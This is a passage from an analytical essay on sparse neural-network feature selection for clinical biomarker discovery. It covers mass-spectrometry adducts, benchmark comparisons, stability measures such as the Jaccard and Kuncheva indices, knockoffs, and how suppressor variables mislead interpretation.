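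One molecule can appear as several features because a mass spectrometer detects charged particles, and a molecule can become charged in different ways. A molecule of 2-hydroxyglutarate, which has a mass of about 148, gives a signal at 147.03 if it loses a proton, 171.03 if it picks up a sodium ion, and 131.03 if it gains a proton and loses water. Chemists call these forms *adducts*. About 1% of carbon atoms are a heavier *isotope*, and a molecule containing one gives a further signal about one unit higher. Each signal has its own column in the data table, and the network treats it as a separate input.

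The list of features therefore shows that the network works largely as a test for one molecule, which a pathologist could not have learned from seven thousand unranked signals. A pathologist who knows this can judge whether the test makes biological sense, and knows which measurement to repeat if a result looks wrong. The test could also be useful in practice, because laboratories usually look for the mutation with an antibody stain, which misses some mutated tumours that only gene sequencing then finds.

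A count of features can also overstate how many separate facts a prediction depends on. The five features in this example amount to one biological fact. The problem is milder in the lung list, where two of the top five features are both N-acetylneuraminic acid, one with an added proton and the other with added sodium. Their correlation is only 0.67, so a reader who checked only the correlations might take them for two molecules.

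Once it is clear that one molecule does most of the work, the network itself looks less necessary. The linear method from 2021 multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results to get two numbers, and assigns the tumour to the class whose centre is nearest. It was 92.0% accurate on the brain tumours, compared with 92.8% for the autoencoder, a difference of less than one tumour. (The linear method started from 25,286 signals because the 2021 study filtered the raw data less.)

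Chemical knowledge could also replace much of the automatic selection. When Chardin and colleagues kept only the 495 signals that they had identified and that showed the expected isotope pattern, the accuracy of PLS-DA rose from 84.1% to 93.2%. This is slightly above the sparse autoencoder's accuracy on the larger table, even though PLS-DA selects no features. They point out that such filtering can discard an unknown molecule that matters. It would therefore be a poor choice for a study meant to discover one. Neither comparison includes the simplest alternative, a single cutoff on the level of 2-hydroxyglutarate, so readers can't tell whether the autoencoder's other inputs improve its predictions.

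The lung and breast lists also contain plausible molecules. The top two lung features are probably creatine riboside and N-acetylneuraminic acid, which the original study of the urine samples had already named as the most important. The breast list consists of beta-alanine, xanthine, uracil, glutamic acid and 2-hydroxyglutaric acid, several of which the original breast study had linked to the oestrogen receptor. These matches show that the network picks up patterns that other methods also find, but they are not independent confirmation because the network and the original studies used the same samples.

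### How many features remain

Chardin and colleagues don't report how many features the projection kept. The top-five lists don't show this either, because they rank features by influence, using separate software that also works on a network that uses every feature. Chardin and colleagues made the same lists for the ordinary network. On the breast data, its top five were the same five molecules as the sparse autoencoder's, and on the lung data, four of the five were the same. So the most informative part of the published results hardly depended on sparse selection.

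Two later papers give counts for the lung data. The first four rows of the table come from Perez, Condat and Barlaud, and the last two from Perez and Barlaud. The $\ell_{2,1}$ norm in the third row is the one used in the group lasso.

| Projection | Radius | Features left, of 2,944 | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,944 | 77.1 |
| $\ell_1$ | 50 | about 1,600 | 79.8 |
| $\ell_{2,1}$ | 50 | about 780 | 78.5 |
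| Exact $\ell_{1,\infty}$ | 0.5 | about 40 | 81.1 |
| Exact $\ell_{1,\infty}$ | 0.75 | about 130 | 80.8 |
| Bilevel $\ell_{1,\infty}$ | 1 | about 120 | 80.6 |

The premise that few features remain is true for these data. The $\ell_{1,\infty}$ projection removed at least 95% of the signals, and the network became more accurate. The two papers used the same urine samples, the same kind of network and the same exact projection, each at the radius with the best accuracy, but one kept about 40 features and the other about 130. Their accuracy was practically the same, so neither number is a reliable count of the molecules that lung cancer changes.

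By these counts, a top-five list may cover an eighth of the inputs or only a twenty-fifth. The remaining inputs could together decide a borderline case, even if each matters little on its own.

### Twelve features chosen by experts

Gille, D'Andrea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Intelligence using a Supervised Autoencoder Neural Network*, used the same kind of network to predict whether a thyroid nodule, a lump in the thyroid gland, is malignant. Their data describe 1,337 nodules from four French hospitals, with 159 features each. They picked the network's 12 inputs before training, guided by the medical literature. Human experts rather than the projection therefore removed 92% of the features.

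The network's most influential input was the TI-RADS score, which grades how suspicious a thyroid nodule looks on ultrasound. The next two were grades that describe how abnormal the nodule's cells look under a microscope. On a scale where the top feature in each run scores 1, these three averaged 0.97, 0.73 and 0.44. The nodule's size came fourth at 0.12, and the fifth feature scored only 0.02. Each of the top three already summarises a specialist's reading of an image or a cell sample, so the network mostly combines expert opinions. This is reasonable, and doctors will recognise every input, but it is very different from finding a few relevant signals among thousands.

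The network was 85.2% accurate, compared with 83.3% for a random forest, 83.2% for PLS-DA and 83.1% for the Lasso. Its lead of about 1.9 points over the random forest corresponds to 25 nodules and is only slightly larger than the spread of each score, about 1.5 points. The Lasso gave the most weight to the same three features, so a hospital that wanted a rule it could write on a card would lose about two points of accuracy by using the Lasso.

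Gille and colleagues also trained a version that penalised missed cancers more heavily. False negatives fell from 10.2% to 7.5%, and false positives rose from 5.3% to 9.1%. If these are shares of all the nodules, as the totals suggest, the change would catch about 36 more cancers and raise about 50 more false alarms. This may well be worthwhile because a missed cancer goes untreated for longer, although a false alarm can lead to unnecessary surgery.

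For about a third of thyroid nodules, examining the cells doesn't settle whether the nodule is benign. Gille and colleagues present their network as a way to avoid unnecessary operations on these patients, but they report its accuracy only for the whole dataset. Doctors most need to know its accuracy on the uncertain nodules. A network that relies heavily on the cell grades could be accurate overall and still help little where those grades are inconclusive.

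### Sparse networks with thousands of inputs

*Predicting human age from LCMS data*, by Peyratout, Lassen and colleagues, is at the other extreme, with a projection that kept thousands of features. They trained a network to predict people's age from 8,038 signals in 8,099 blood samples. The samples came from people whom the Danish police suspected of driving under the influence of drugs, so the features are limited evidence about ageing in general.

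The network predicts a number instead of a class, so Peyratout and colleagues measure its performance by the *root mean square error*. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. The average age in the sample was 28.9 years, with a standard deviation of 9.2, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 9.2 years. The table shows the network's error on the 10% of samples they kept out of training.

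| Features used | Error, years |
|---|---|
| 8,038 (all) | 5.78 |
| 4,983 | 5.66 |
| 2,694 | 5.71 |

The best network drops more than a third of the signals and lowers the error by 0.12 years, or about six weeks. A smaller network, with 2,694 features, drops two-thirds of the signals and lowers the error by less than four weeks. These gains are small compared with an error of more than five and a half years, but removing that many signals without losing accuracy is useful. The first layer has 300 units, so the smaller network still has about 808,000 weights connecting its inputs to that layer. It is sparse compared with the full network, but nobody could read through a list of its inputs, let alone follow how it combines them.

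Peyratout and colleagues prefer the network with about 2,500 features partly because it had the lowest *Wasserstein distance* (1.32, against 1.48 with 4,983 features). This measures how much the distribution of predicted ages differs from the distribution of true ages. It can show whether a network pulls all its predictions towards the average, but it does not depend on who received which prediction. If a network predicted 60 for a 20-year-old and 20 for a 60-year-old, the distance would be the same as if both predictions were correct. A lower distance is therefore a weak reason for choosing one list of features over another when the aim is to predict each person's age.

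The most influential features were fairly consistent. The two sparse networks share eight of their top ten features, and each shares four with the top ten from the original study of these blood samples, which used a different method. All three lists begin with the same three features in the same order. Much of this agreement is expected because all three analyses used the same samples. Peyratout and colleagues add that influence levels off quickly after the first few features, so many of the others may change rank between runs.

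Even a top-ten list can be hard to interpret if its features haven't been identified. The original study could identify only its first four features, and three of these appear in each of the sparse networks' lists. The other seven entries in each list are codes such as M344T54, which give a signal's mass and when it left the separation column. A biologist can't connect such a code to ageing until a chemist identifies the molecule.

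### Patients from elsewhere

None of these studies tested a trained network on patients from a hospital outside the training data. Peyratout and colleagues describe their held-out 10% as "external validation", but those samples came from the same group of drivers and the same laboratory as the training samples. Testing on them guards against overfitting to individual people, but it cannot detect whether the network relies on something peculiar to the laboratory, such as its instruments or sample tubes, because the training and test samples share it.

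Later uses of the method have also come from overlapping research teams. Gille and colleagues reused the lung and breast data in their semi-supervised study, so their results come from new runs on the same patients. Gille also co-authored *Detecting subtle transcriptomic perturbations induced by lncRNAs knock-down* (Truchi, Lacoux and colleagues, 2024), which applied a sparse supervised autoencoder to gene activity in single lung-cancer cells to find those that had responded when the researchers switched off particular genes. According to Peyratout and colleagues, the projection kept hundreds of genes in that study and raised accuracy by about 10% over a standard network. This is encouraging for laboratory research, but the samples were cells in an experiment, not patients.

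Some studies could have run a stricter test on the data they already had. The brain tumours came from tissue banks in Nice and Montpellier, and the thyroid nodules came from four hospitals. Researchers could train a classifier on samples from some sites and test it on samples from another, although with only 88 brain tumours the result would be imprecise.

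## Whether the selected features are the relevant ones and would be found again

A network can predict well in every hospital that tests it even if a second research team would select different features. We therefore need evidence beyond accuracy to support the second premise of the argument from few inputs, that the selected features are relevant and would be selected again.

### Two kinds of relevance

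Whether a feature matters depends partly on which other features are available. A feature is *strongly relevant* if losing it makes the best possible prediction worse even when all the other features remain. If $X_i$ is the feature, $X_{-i}$ all the others and $Y$ the class, this means

$$P(Y\mid X_i,\,X_{-i})\neq P(Y\mid X_{-i}).$$

A feature is *weakly relevant* if it adds nothing to a prediction that uses all the other features, but improves one that uses only some of them. A feature is irrelevant if it never improves the prediction, whichever other features are used.

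Suppose one molecule is enough to make a diagnosis, and a mass spectrometer records it as two signals that always rise and fall together. Either signal can replace the other, so both are only weakly relevant. A method that kept only strongly relevant features would discard both and lose the information needed for the diagnosis. The smallest sufficient set of features contains one of the two signals, but the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

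Researchers can therefore want two different lists. A laboratory designing a cheap blood test wants the smallest set of features that predicts well, so one of the two signals is enough. A biologist studying the disease wants every informative feature, because a gene that is redundant for prediction may be the one that a drug can act on. Sparse methods are designed to find the small set. They penalize or limit extra features, so they tend to drop those that add no new information, although the brain-tumour results still included several 2-hydroxyglutarate signals. A reader who treats a sparse list as a complete list of what the disease changes will wrongly conclude that the missing genes have nothing to do with it.

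### Finding features when the answer is known

Researchers seldom know which features are relevant in patient data, so they test selection methods on artificial data. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, tried about 20 methods on five such problems with 1,000 samples each. In four of the problems, every feature is a random number between 0 and 1:

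- **Ring.** Two features are the coordinates of a point, and the points in a ring around the centre form the positive class. Each coordinate carries some information by itself.
- **XOR.** A sample is positive if exactly one of two features exceeds 0.5. Either feature alone is useless, but the two together determine the class.
- **Ring + XOR.** Four features matter, and a sample is positive if it meets either condition.
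- **Ring + XOR + sum.** Two further features matter, and a sample is also positive if their sum, plus some noise, is large enough.

The fifth problem comes from a causal graph in which seven features influence the outcome and 74 others are linked to it only indirectly.

Passemiers and colleagues added more and more irrelevant features to the first four problems, up to a total of 2,048. If a problem has $p$ informative features, a method's score is the share of them that it ranks in its top $p$. For example, a method that ranks only one of the two XOR features in its top two scores 50%.

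The table gives average scores in per cent. The averages include the easiest versions, which have no irrelevant features, so every method scores 100% on them. Even a random ranking would therefore average 18% to 25%, as calculated in the bottom row.

| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring + XOR | Ring + XOR + sum | Causal graph (7 features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |
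| TreeSHAP | 100.0 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 28.6 |
| mRMR | 100.0 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 16.7 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 14.3 |
| CancelOut (sigmoid) | 34.1 | 60.6 | 37.5 | 55.8 | 16.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 33.3 | 56.8 | 34.6 | 53.9 | 14.3 |
| DeepPINK | 21.2 | 34.1 | 21.2 | 48.3 | 14.3 |
| FSNet | 20.5 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Random ranking | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 | – |

None of the top three methods uses a neural network. A random forest ranks features by how well its splits on them separate the classes, and TreeSHAP divides the forest's predictions among the features. The third, mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), selects features that share much information with the class and little with one another. All three found both ring features even among 2,048. They succeed because each ring coordinate is informative on its own, so any split on it makes the groups slightly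 purer.

XOR removes that advantage. Splitting on one XOR feature leaves the classes as mixed as before, so a tree-building algorithm has no basis for choosing it first. mRMR scores relevance one feature at a time, so its relevance score can't distinguish an XOR feature from noise. LassoNet did best on this problem, which is surprising because it penalises each feature's direct connection to the output and neither XOR feature has a direct effect. It found both features every time the total was 512 or less. Its average of 81.8% implies that it found neither among 1,024 or 2,048, so it failed abruptly at about one feature per sample.

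The other networks failed mainly because they overfit. An ordinary network with two layers of 16 units could fit all 1,000 labels from just 64 features, all of them irrelevant. LassoNet did not do this even with 2,048 irrelevant features, probably because it uses cross-validation to decide how many features to keep. Passemiers and colleagues also spent up to 12 hours per dataset searching for better network settings, but the AUC on the ring and XOR problems stayed around 0.57.

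The benchmark is indirect evidence about the clinical networks because it did not include the projection methods of Barlaud and colleagues. It did include CancelOut, which puts one adjustable weight in front of each input and resembles the selection layer of Suwa and colleagues. CancelOut was only slightly better than DeepLIFT, an influence measure that the benchmark applied to an ordinary network. This comparison is relevant to the clinical studies because their lists of top features also come from influence measures. The ten measures in the benchmark scored within five points of one another on every problem, which suggests that the network limited the scores and that a better measure would have helped little.

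These problems are deliberately hard. Few clinical outcomes depend on two features that are each useless alone, and any method in the table would easily find a molecule that is 33 times as abundant in one class as in the other. But 1,000 samples is more than most gene-expression studies have. It seems reasonable to expect a sparse network to find a few strong signals, and to doubt that it will find features that matter only in combination.

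Passemiers and colleagues also ran the methods on 11 standard datasets described as real. The relevant features in these datasets are not public, so they trained a random forest on each method's top-ranked features and scored its predictions. Among the selection methods, random forest had the best average rank and LassoNet came second, but most of the scores were almost the same. On ARCENE, a cancer mass-spectrometry dataset, every method scored between 0.87 and 0.90 out of 1, as expected when each kept 7,000 of the 10,000 features. The differences were much larger on MADELON, where the methods had to choose 20 features. Random forest scored 0.97, LassoNet 0.95 and DeepLIFT 0.62. MADELON is artificial, and its classes depend on combinations of features, so this result agrees with those on the synthetic problems. Scoring with a random forest may also favour the features that a random forest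 chose.

### Scoring a list by its predictions

Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, object that random noise is too easy to remove and that real tables rarely contain it. They took 12 real datasets, on subjects such as housing, forest cover and hand gestures, and added three kinds of features: random numbers, noisy copies of original features, and products of two original features. They scored each method's selection by how well a new network trained on it predicted.

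When half the features were random numbers, every selection method had a better average rank than a standard network using all the features. The tree method XGBoost tied for first with Deep Lasso, a new method that penalises a network according to how strongly its error responds to each feature. A simple test of one feature at a time came close behind, while LassoNet and the group lasso ranked in the lower half. Deep Lasso's advantage was clearest on the noisy copies and the products.

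Scoring a list of features by how well it predicts suits the laboratory that wants a cheap test. A noisy copy of a relevant feature is also relevant, and a list with the copy instead of the original scores nearly as well if the copy predicts nearly as well. The biologist would want to know about both, but the score does not reward finding the second. The datasets also had far more samples than features, so the benchmark cannot show which method would do best with 88 patients.

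More recently, *You Only Train Once* (Chopard, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) introduces YOTO, a network that learns which genes to use as it learns to predict, narrowing them to a number set by the researcher, and tests it on gene activity in about 64,000 single immune cells from 20 people, some healthy and some with COVID-19. For recognising cell types, a version of mRMR chose the sets of 16 and 32 genes with the highest F1 scores, and YOTO chose the best set of 64. F1 scores fall when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.

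With 64 genes, YOTO reached an F1 score of 94.5% for disease status, but this is weak evidence that the genes reflect the disease. Chopard and colleagues split the data by cell, so cells from the same person appear in both training and testing. They also trained the network to identify which person a cell came from, which it did with an F1 score of 74.9%. A network that can identify the person can predict disease status correctly without using any gene that COVID-19 affects. They acknowledge that their split may favour such patient-specific signals, and leave the search for markers that hold across patients to future work.

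### Limiting false selections with knockoffs

None of these scores tells a researcher how many features on a particular list are mistakes. *Knockoffs* offer a limit on that share. For each feature, the researcher generates an artificial twin that is related to all the other features in the same way as the original. The twin is made without looking at the outcome, so it cannot add any information about it. DeepPINK trains a network on the originals and the twins together, and computes

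$$W_i = (\text{importance of feature } i) - (\text{importance of its knockoff}).$$

If a feature adds nothing, the network has no reason to prefer it to its twin, and $W_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones arose by chance. To keep the expected share of false selections below a limit $q$, the researcher uses the smallest cutoff $t$ for which

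$$\frac{1+\#\{i: W_i\le -t\}}{\#\{i: W_i\ge t\}}\le q,$$

and selects the features with $W_i\ge t$. If 30 features lie above the cutoff and two lie below $-t$, the estimated share is 3/30, or 10%.

The limit holds for any network and any number of patients, but only if the researcher knows how the features vary together. With 10,000 genes there are about 50 million pairs, and data from 88 patients give only rough estimates of their correlations. The limit also applies to the average over many repetitions of the study, so a single list can contain a larger share of mistakes.

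The guarantee counts a feature as false if it adds nothing once all the other features are known. Selecting a weakly relevant feature is a mistake by this standard, even if that feature is an excellent marker on its own. Near-duplicates are also a problem, because a feature's twin has to match the near-duplicate as closely as the feature itself does. This makes the twin almost identical to the feature, and the network can hardly distinguish them.

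The formula also sets a minimum length for the list. With $q$ at 10%, the numerator is at least 1, so the method has to select at least ten features or none. It could not return only five signals from a single molecule, however decisive they were.

DeepPINK's poor results in the table are consistent with the guarantee, because Passemiers and colleagues scored its ranking of the features without applying the cutoff. In the first four problems the features are independent and uniformly distributed, so fresh random numbers are perfect knockoffs, but DeepPINK still ranked the ring features hardly better than chance. A limit on false selections is of little use if the network cannot find the true ones, because selecting no features would also satisfy the limit. Passemiers and colleagues suspect that two redundant layers in DeepPINK made its training unreliable, and training became more stable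 when they removed one.

### Measuring whether a list comes back

Without a known answer, researchers can at least check whether the same features come back when they repeat the selection. The simplest measure of overlap between two lists $A$ and $B$ is the *Jaccard index*, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear on at least one list:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

It does not allow for chance. Two random lists of $k$ features out of $n$ share $k^2/n$ on average, and the *Kuncheva index*, which Ludmila Kuncheva proposed in 2007, subtracts this amount. If the lists share $r$ features, the index is

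$$K=\frac{r-k^2/n}{k-k^2/n}.$$

The Kuncheva index is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. Two random lists of 50 features out of 10,000 share 0.25 of a feature on average. If two actual lists share 10, the Jaccard index is 10/90, or 0.11, and the Kuncheva index is 9.75/49.75, or about 0.20. Chance matters more when there are fewer features to choose from. With only 100 features, two random lists of 50 share 25 on average, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33 by chance alone and a Kuncheva index of 0.

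Both indices compare only feature names, so if one list contains a molecule's sodium signal and the other contains its proton signal, the indices count this as a disagreement.

Lan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Mining Stable Disease Biomarkers*, ran an unusually strict test of stability. They divided 453 people with lung cancer and 563 healthy people into five non-overlapping groups, and each method chose its top 50 genes in each group from data on gene activity in the blood. The table gives the average number of genes that two groups' lists share, and each method's F1 score from a separate experiment in which a support vector machine used that method's genes.

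| Method | Genes shared by two lists of 50 | Genes shared by all five lists | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-GNN (the authors' own) | 23.2 | 9 | 0.915 |
| MCFS | 25.7 | 1 | 0.818 |
| Fastcan | 2.6 | 0 | 0.827 |
| DFS, a neural method | 2.7 | 0 | 0.754 |
| CFS-master | 0.3 | 0 | 0.785 |

MCFS and Fastcan led to almost equally accurate classifiers, but the lists MCFS selected from different people's data shared ten times as many genes as Fastcan's did. Accurate prediction is therefore not evidence that the same genes would be selected again in other patients. The stability of MCFS is not evidence that its genes are relevant either, because MCFS never uses the diagnosis. For example, it would reliably pick genes that differ between men and women, whether or not they had anything to do with cancer.

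Causal-GNN did well on both counts. This may be partly because it scores genes one at a time, so a gene is not dropped when a similar gene is already on the list. It also uses the same database of gene interactions in every group, so some of the agreement between its lists comes from the database rather than the patients' data. Even so, two of its lists, each based on about 200 people, differ in more than half their genes.

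### Why so many lists predict equally well

Several studies had published sets of genes that predicted survival in breast cancer, but the sets had almost no genes in common. In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) showed that gene lists can differ greatly even within one dataset, analysed by one method. They took the dataset from one of the earlier studies, kept its original method, and changed only which patients they used to select the genes. The list changed greatly, and they could produce many lists that predicted equally well. They attributed this to the fact that many genes are correlated with survival, the correlations are similar in strength, and each correlation varies considerably from one group of patients to another.

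As a rough calculation, suppose the true correlation with the outcome is 0.30 for one gene and 0.25 for another. With 88 patients, each measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.10, and the difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.14, so the weaker gene will look stronger in more than a third of studies. When hundreds of genes lie this close together, chance partly determines which ones make the top 50. With 5,000 patients, the weaker gene would look stronger in less than 1% of studies. In a 2006 follow-up, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany estimated that it would take several thousand breast-cancer patients for two lists to share half their genes.

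Sparsity adds to the problem when features are correlated. If two genes carry nearly the same information and a method keeps only one, a difference of a few patients in the data can change which one it keeps. A method that keeps both avoids this instability. Shortening a list can therefore make it less reproducible, so the first premise, that few features remain, is in tension with the second.

The choice of features can change even when the patients stay the same. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) study the *Rashomon set*, the models whose accuracy is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. For each condition they trained 100 networks on the same data, varying the starting weights, the order of the samples, the units temporarily switched off during training (dropout), or all three. They then compared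 the most influential features in pairs of networks that had nearly equal accuracy and gave the same answer for the same sample.

Networks of similar accuracy could rely on different features, and the overlap on tabular data was generally lowest when the starting weights varied. These were easy conditions, with at least 5,000 samples and at most 617 features. The networks used all their inputs, so the comparison was between rankings of features by influence, not lists of selected features. But the projection selects features from the weights of such a network, so different starting weights will probably change the list. Fixing the random seed lets other researchers reproduce a result exactly, but it only hides this variation.

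### Different genes, same processes

Researchers often reply that the individual genes matter less than the processes they take part in. Two lists that contain different genes from the same signalling pathway may describe the same biology. Chopard and colleagues make this case with 22,160 cells from the visual cortex of mice. They ran YOTO with three random seeds and selected 64 of 10,000 genes each time. Changing the seed changed both the starting weights and the way the data were split.

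The lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.329, which corresponds to about 32 shared genes, or half of each list, and a Kuncheva index of about 0.49. Two random lists would share 0.41 genes on average, so the overlap is roughly 80 times what chance would produce, although Chopard and colleagues put it at more than three orders of magnitude above chance. The genes common to all three lists were much more likely than others to be known markers of cell types.

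Chopard and colleagues then looked up each list in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that assigns genes to biological processes. The highest-ranked processes, such as synaptic transmission and axon guidance, were similar in all three runs. They conclude that the network reliably finds the same biological programmes even when the genes differ.

This may be right, but the comparison needs a baseline that they do not report. The cells come from brain tissue, and the 10,000 candidates are the genes whose activity varies most among those cells, so many candidates are probably involved in how neurons work. Suppose a process involves 600 of the genome's 20,000 genes, and 500 of those are among the candidates. A random list of 64 candidates will contain 3.2 genes from this process on average, compared with 1.9 for a random list of 64 genes from the whole genome. If the analysis uses the whole genome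 for comparison, random lists of candidates will tend to point to this process, and so agree with one another, even without any feature selection. Catalogue entries also overlap, so a few genes can bring up several related processes.

The 32 shared genes also help explain the agreement, since two lists that share half their genes will point to similar processes. A better test would remove the shared genes and check whether the remaining 32 on each list still agree more than random lists from the same candidates do. If they did, this would support the idea that correlated genes substitute for one another.

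Even a successful test would support only part of the premise. It would support a claim such as "this classifier depends on synaptic genes", which may be all a biologist wants at an early stage. But a laboratory could not use it to decide which 64 genes to measure, and it would not justify a drug company in pursuing one gene on the list when another run would have replaced it. The processes are also easier to find again than the genes, because there are fewer of them and the broad ones fit many lists.

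### Attempts to make lists more stable

*Stability selection*, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, repeats the selection on many random halves of the patients and keeps the features that appear in a large share of the runs. It comes with a bound on mistakes. If each run selects $q$ of $n$ features on average, and a feature has to appear in a share $\pi$ of the runs (more than half), the expected number of false selections is at most

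$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,n}.$$

With 50 features per run out of 10,000 and a threshold of 90%, the bound is 0.31 false features. The proof assumes that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected and that the method is no worse than guessing. The first assumption is doubtful for genes, whose correlations differ widely.

If two relevant genes are interchangeable and each run picks one of them at random, each appears in about half the runs and neither reaches 90%. The final list then omits both, although every run selected one. Grouping correlated features before selection would help, but the result would be a list of groups rather than individual features. For a neural network, the procedure also means training perhaps a hundred times, each time on half the data (44 of the 88 brain tumours). Passemiers and colleagues suggest that averaging over resampled data could make neural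 methods more stable, but they did not test this because it would take too much computing time.

*Adversarial LassoNet* tries to make a single run more stable. For each training sample it calculates the small change in the measurements that would increase the error most, and trains LassoNet on a mixture of the original and the altered sample:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L(x,y)+\alpha\,\mathcal L(x+r^*,y),\qquad r^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal L}{\|\nabla_x\mathcal L\|}.$$

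Here $\rho$ is the size of the change and $\alpha$ is its weight in training. The idea is that a feature that fits the sample by accident tends to be sensitive to such changes, so training makes the network rely on it less.

The measured improvement in agreement between runs is small. The Jaccard index rose from 0.456 to 0.519 on coloured images of digits, and from 0.66 to 0.71 on mouse proteins. The new method also kept slightly more of the proteins (37.6% against 34.8%), and longer lists overlap more by chance. The Kuncheva index, which corrects for chance overlap, rose from about 0.69 to 0.73 on the proteins. The runs differed in their random seeds, so these figures do not show whether the same features would be selected again in data from new patients.

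The paper's medical dataset is closer to the clinical problem, with 1,264 measurements of scattered light from each of 87 samples for lung-cancer screening. The paper reports accuracy for these data but no stability index. With about 250 features, the new training raised accuracy from 62.1% to 76.4%. With about 120 features, it lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 52.9%, which is worse than always predicting the larger class if the test samples have the same mix as the whole dataset. Each test set has only about 17 samples, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the method seems to work only when the list of features is fairly long, which is a drawback if the list is meant to be short enough to read.

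Another approach brings in knowledge from outside the data. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, ask a language model to score each feature from 1 to 5 for its likely importance, based on its name and a description of the study. They use the scores in a linear regression that gives each feature a prior probability of belonging in the model. For a feature with score $w_i$, that probability is

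$$\theta_i=s\,\frac{w_i^{\eta}}{\text{average of } w^{\eta}},$$

where $s$ is the overall share of features expected to matter and $\eta$ determines how much the scores count. With $s$ at 2%, $\eta$ at 1 and an average score of 2, a feature with a score of 5 starts at 5% and one with a score of 1 starts at 1%. If $\eta$ is 0, every feature starts at 2%. The method estimates $\eta$ from the data, so it can disregard scores that do not fit.

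In simulations with 1,000 features, 20 of them relevant, and 100 samples, the ordinary version of the regression recovered the relevant features with an F1 score of 0.325. Accurate feature scores raised the F1 score to nearly 1, and random feature scores did almost no harm. An earlier method, LLM-Lasso, was less robust. With mediocre feature scores, its error was up to 1.64 times that of the plain Lasso, and in one such test it never selected a relevant feature that the language model had given the lowest score.

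Skinner and colleagues then predicted kidney injury after heart surgery in five groups of 163 to 265 patients, with more than 1,000 features each. The scores reduced the average error by about 5%. Because of the scores, the regression also selected the number of red blood cell transfusions, which the ordinary version had missed and which doctors already link to kidney injury. In one group, the researchers repeated the analysis with 25 sets of scores from five differently worded prompts, and 24 sets improved the predictions.

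These tests concern prediction and the wording of the prompt. Skinner and colleagues did not compare the features selected from separate samples of patients, and their models are linear, so it is unclear whether the same scores would make a sparse network select features more consistently. Even if they did, two hospitals using the same scores would tend to select the same features partly because both start from the same published literature, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation. A marker not yet in the literature would start with a low score, which the patients' data would have to outweigh.

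## What a selected feature says about the disease

Even if a network selects the same molecule in every sample of patients, this supports only the claim that the network uses the molecule, not that the molecule is associated with the disease or plays a part in it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) calls it invalid to infer a feature's statistical relation to the outcome from its influence on a model's decision.

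The third premise of the argument from few inputs is that researchers can learn something about the disease from the selected features. This requires at least an association between the features and the disease. A biologist looking for a drug target also needs a causal link, because a drug that changes only a by-product of a tumour will not treat the tumour.

### A useful feature with no link to the disease

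In a hypothetical blood test, marker 1 is a disease signal plus noise, and marker 2 is the same noise without the signal. The signal is 1 in ill people and 0 in healthy people, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If half the people are ill, the best cutoff on marker 1 classifies about 60% of people correctly, and marker 2 alone does no better than chance. But marker 1 minus marker 2 equals the signal exactly, so a rule that uses this difference classifies everyone correctly. The rule's weights are 1 and −1, so marker 2 has as large a weight as marker 1 even though it is unrelated to the disease.

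Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, with a heartbeat as the noise in a brain recording. In another of their examples, a channel with no signal needs twice the weight of the informative one. The channel with no signal has a correlation of 0.04 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel, but combining the two raises the correlation to 0.92. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

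A feature like marker 2 is called a *suppressor*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model predicts better if it compares each person's blood pressure with the normal value for that age. Age then influences the prediction even though the disease is equally common at all ages.

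Urine tests could have the same problem. Drinking a lot of water lowers the concentration of every molecule in urine. The waste product creatinine shows roughly how dilute a sample is. On a logarithmic scale, correcting for dilution means subtracting creatinine's signal from another molecule's, so a network could select creatinine for the same reason that the rule above uses marker 2. Researchers often make this correction before the analysis, as Dalal, Tada and colleagues did in *Urinary Metabolite Diagnostic and Prognostic Liquid Biopsy Biomarkers of Lung Cancer* (2024).

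Sparse selection does not remove suppressors. Dropping marker 2 would reduce accuracy from 100% to 60%, so a good selection method will keep it. That loss of accuracy also makes marker 2 strongly relevant. The selected features can therefore all be relevant, as the second premise requires, even if some of them have nothing to do with the disease. *Shared and unique brain network features*, which uses head movement as its hypothetical suppressor, warns that interpreting a model's selected features can be as misleading as interpreting its weights.

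### How far the remedy extends to networks

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each feature's weight with its covariance with the model's output:

$$a_i=\operatorname{Cov}\big(x_i,\,f(x)\big).$$

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In the example, the output is marker 1 minus marker 2, which is the disease signal. Its covariance is 0.25 with marker 1 and 0 with marker 2. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same result for a similar pair of features.

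Software can calculate this covariance for any model, including a network. *Translating phenotypic prediction models from big to small anatomical MRI data* applied it to predictions of cognitive scores from brain scans, including some from a deep network. But covariance captures only a straight-line relation across all patients. If a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, as in the XOR problem, neither gene covaries with the output of a perfect classifier. The correction would therefore mark both genes as irrelevant, even though they alone determine the disease.

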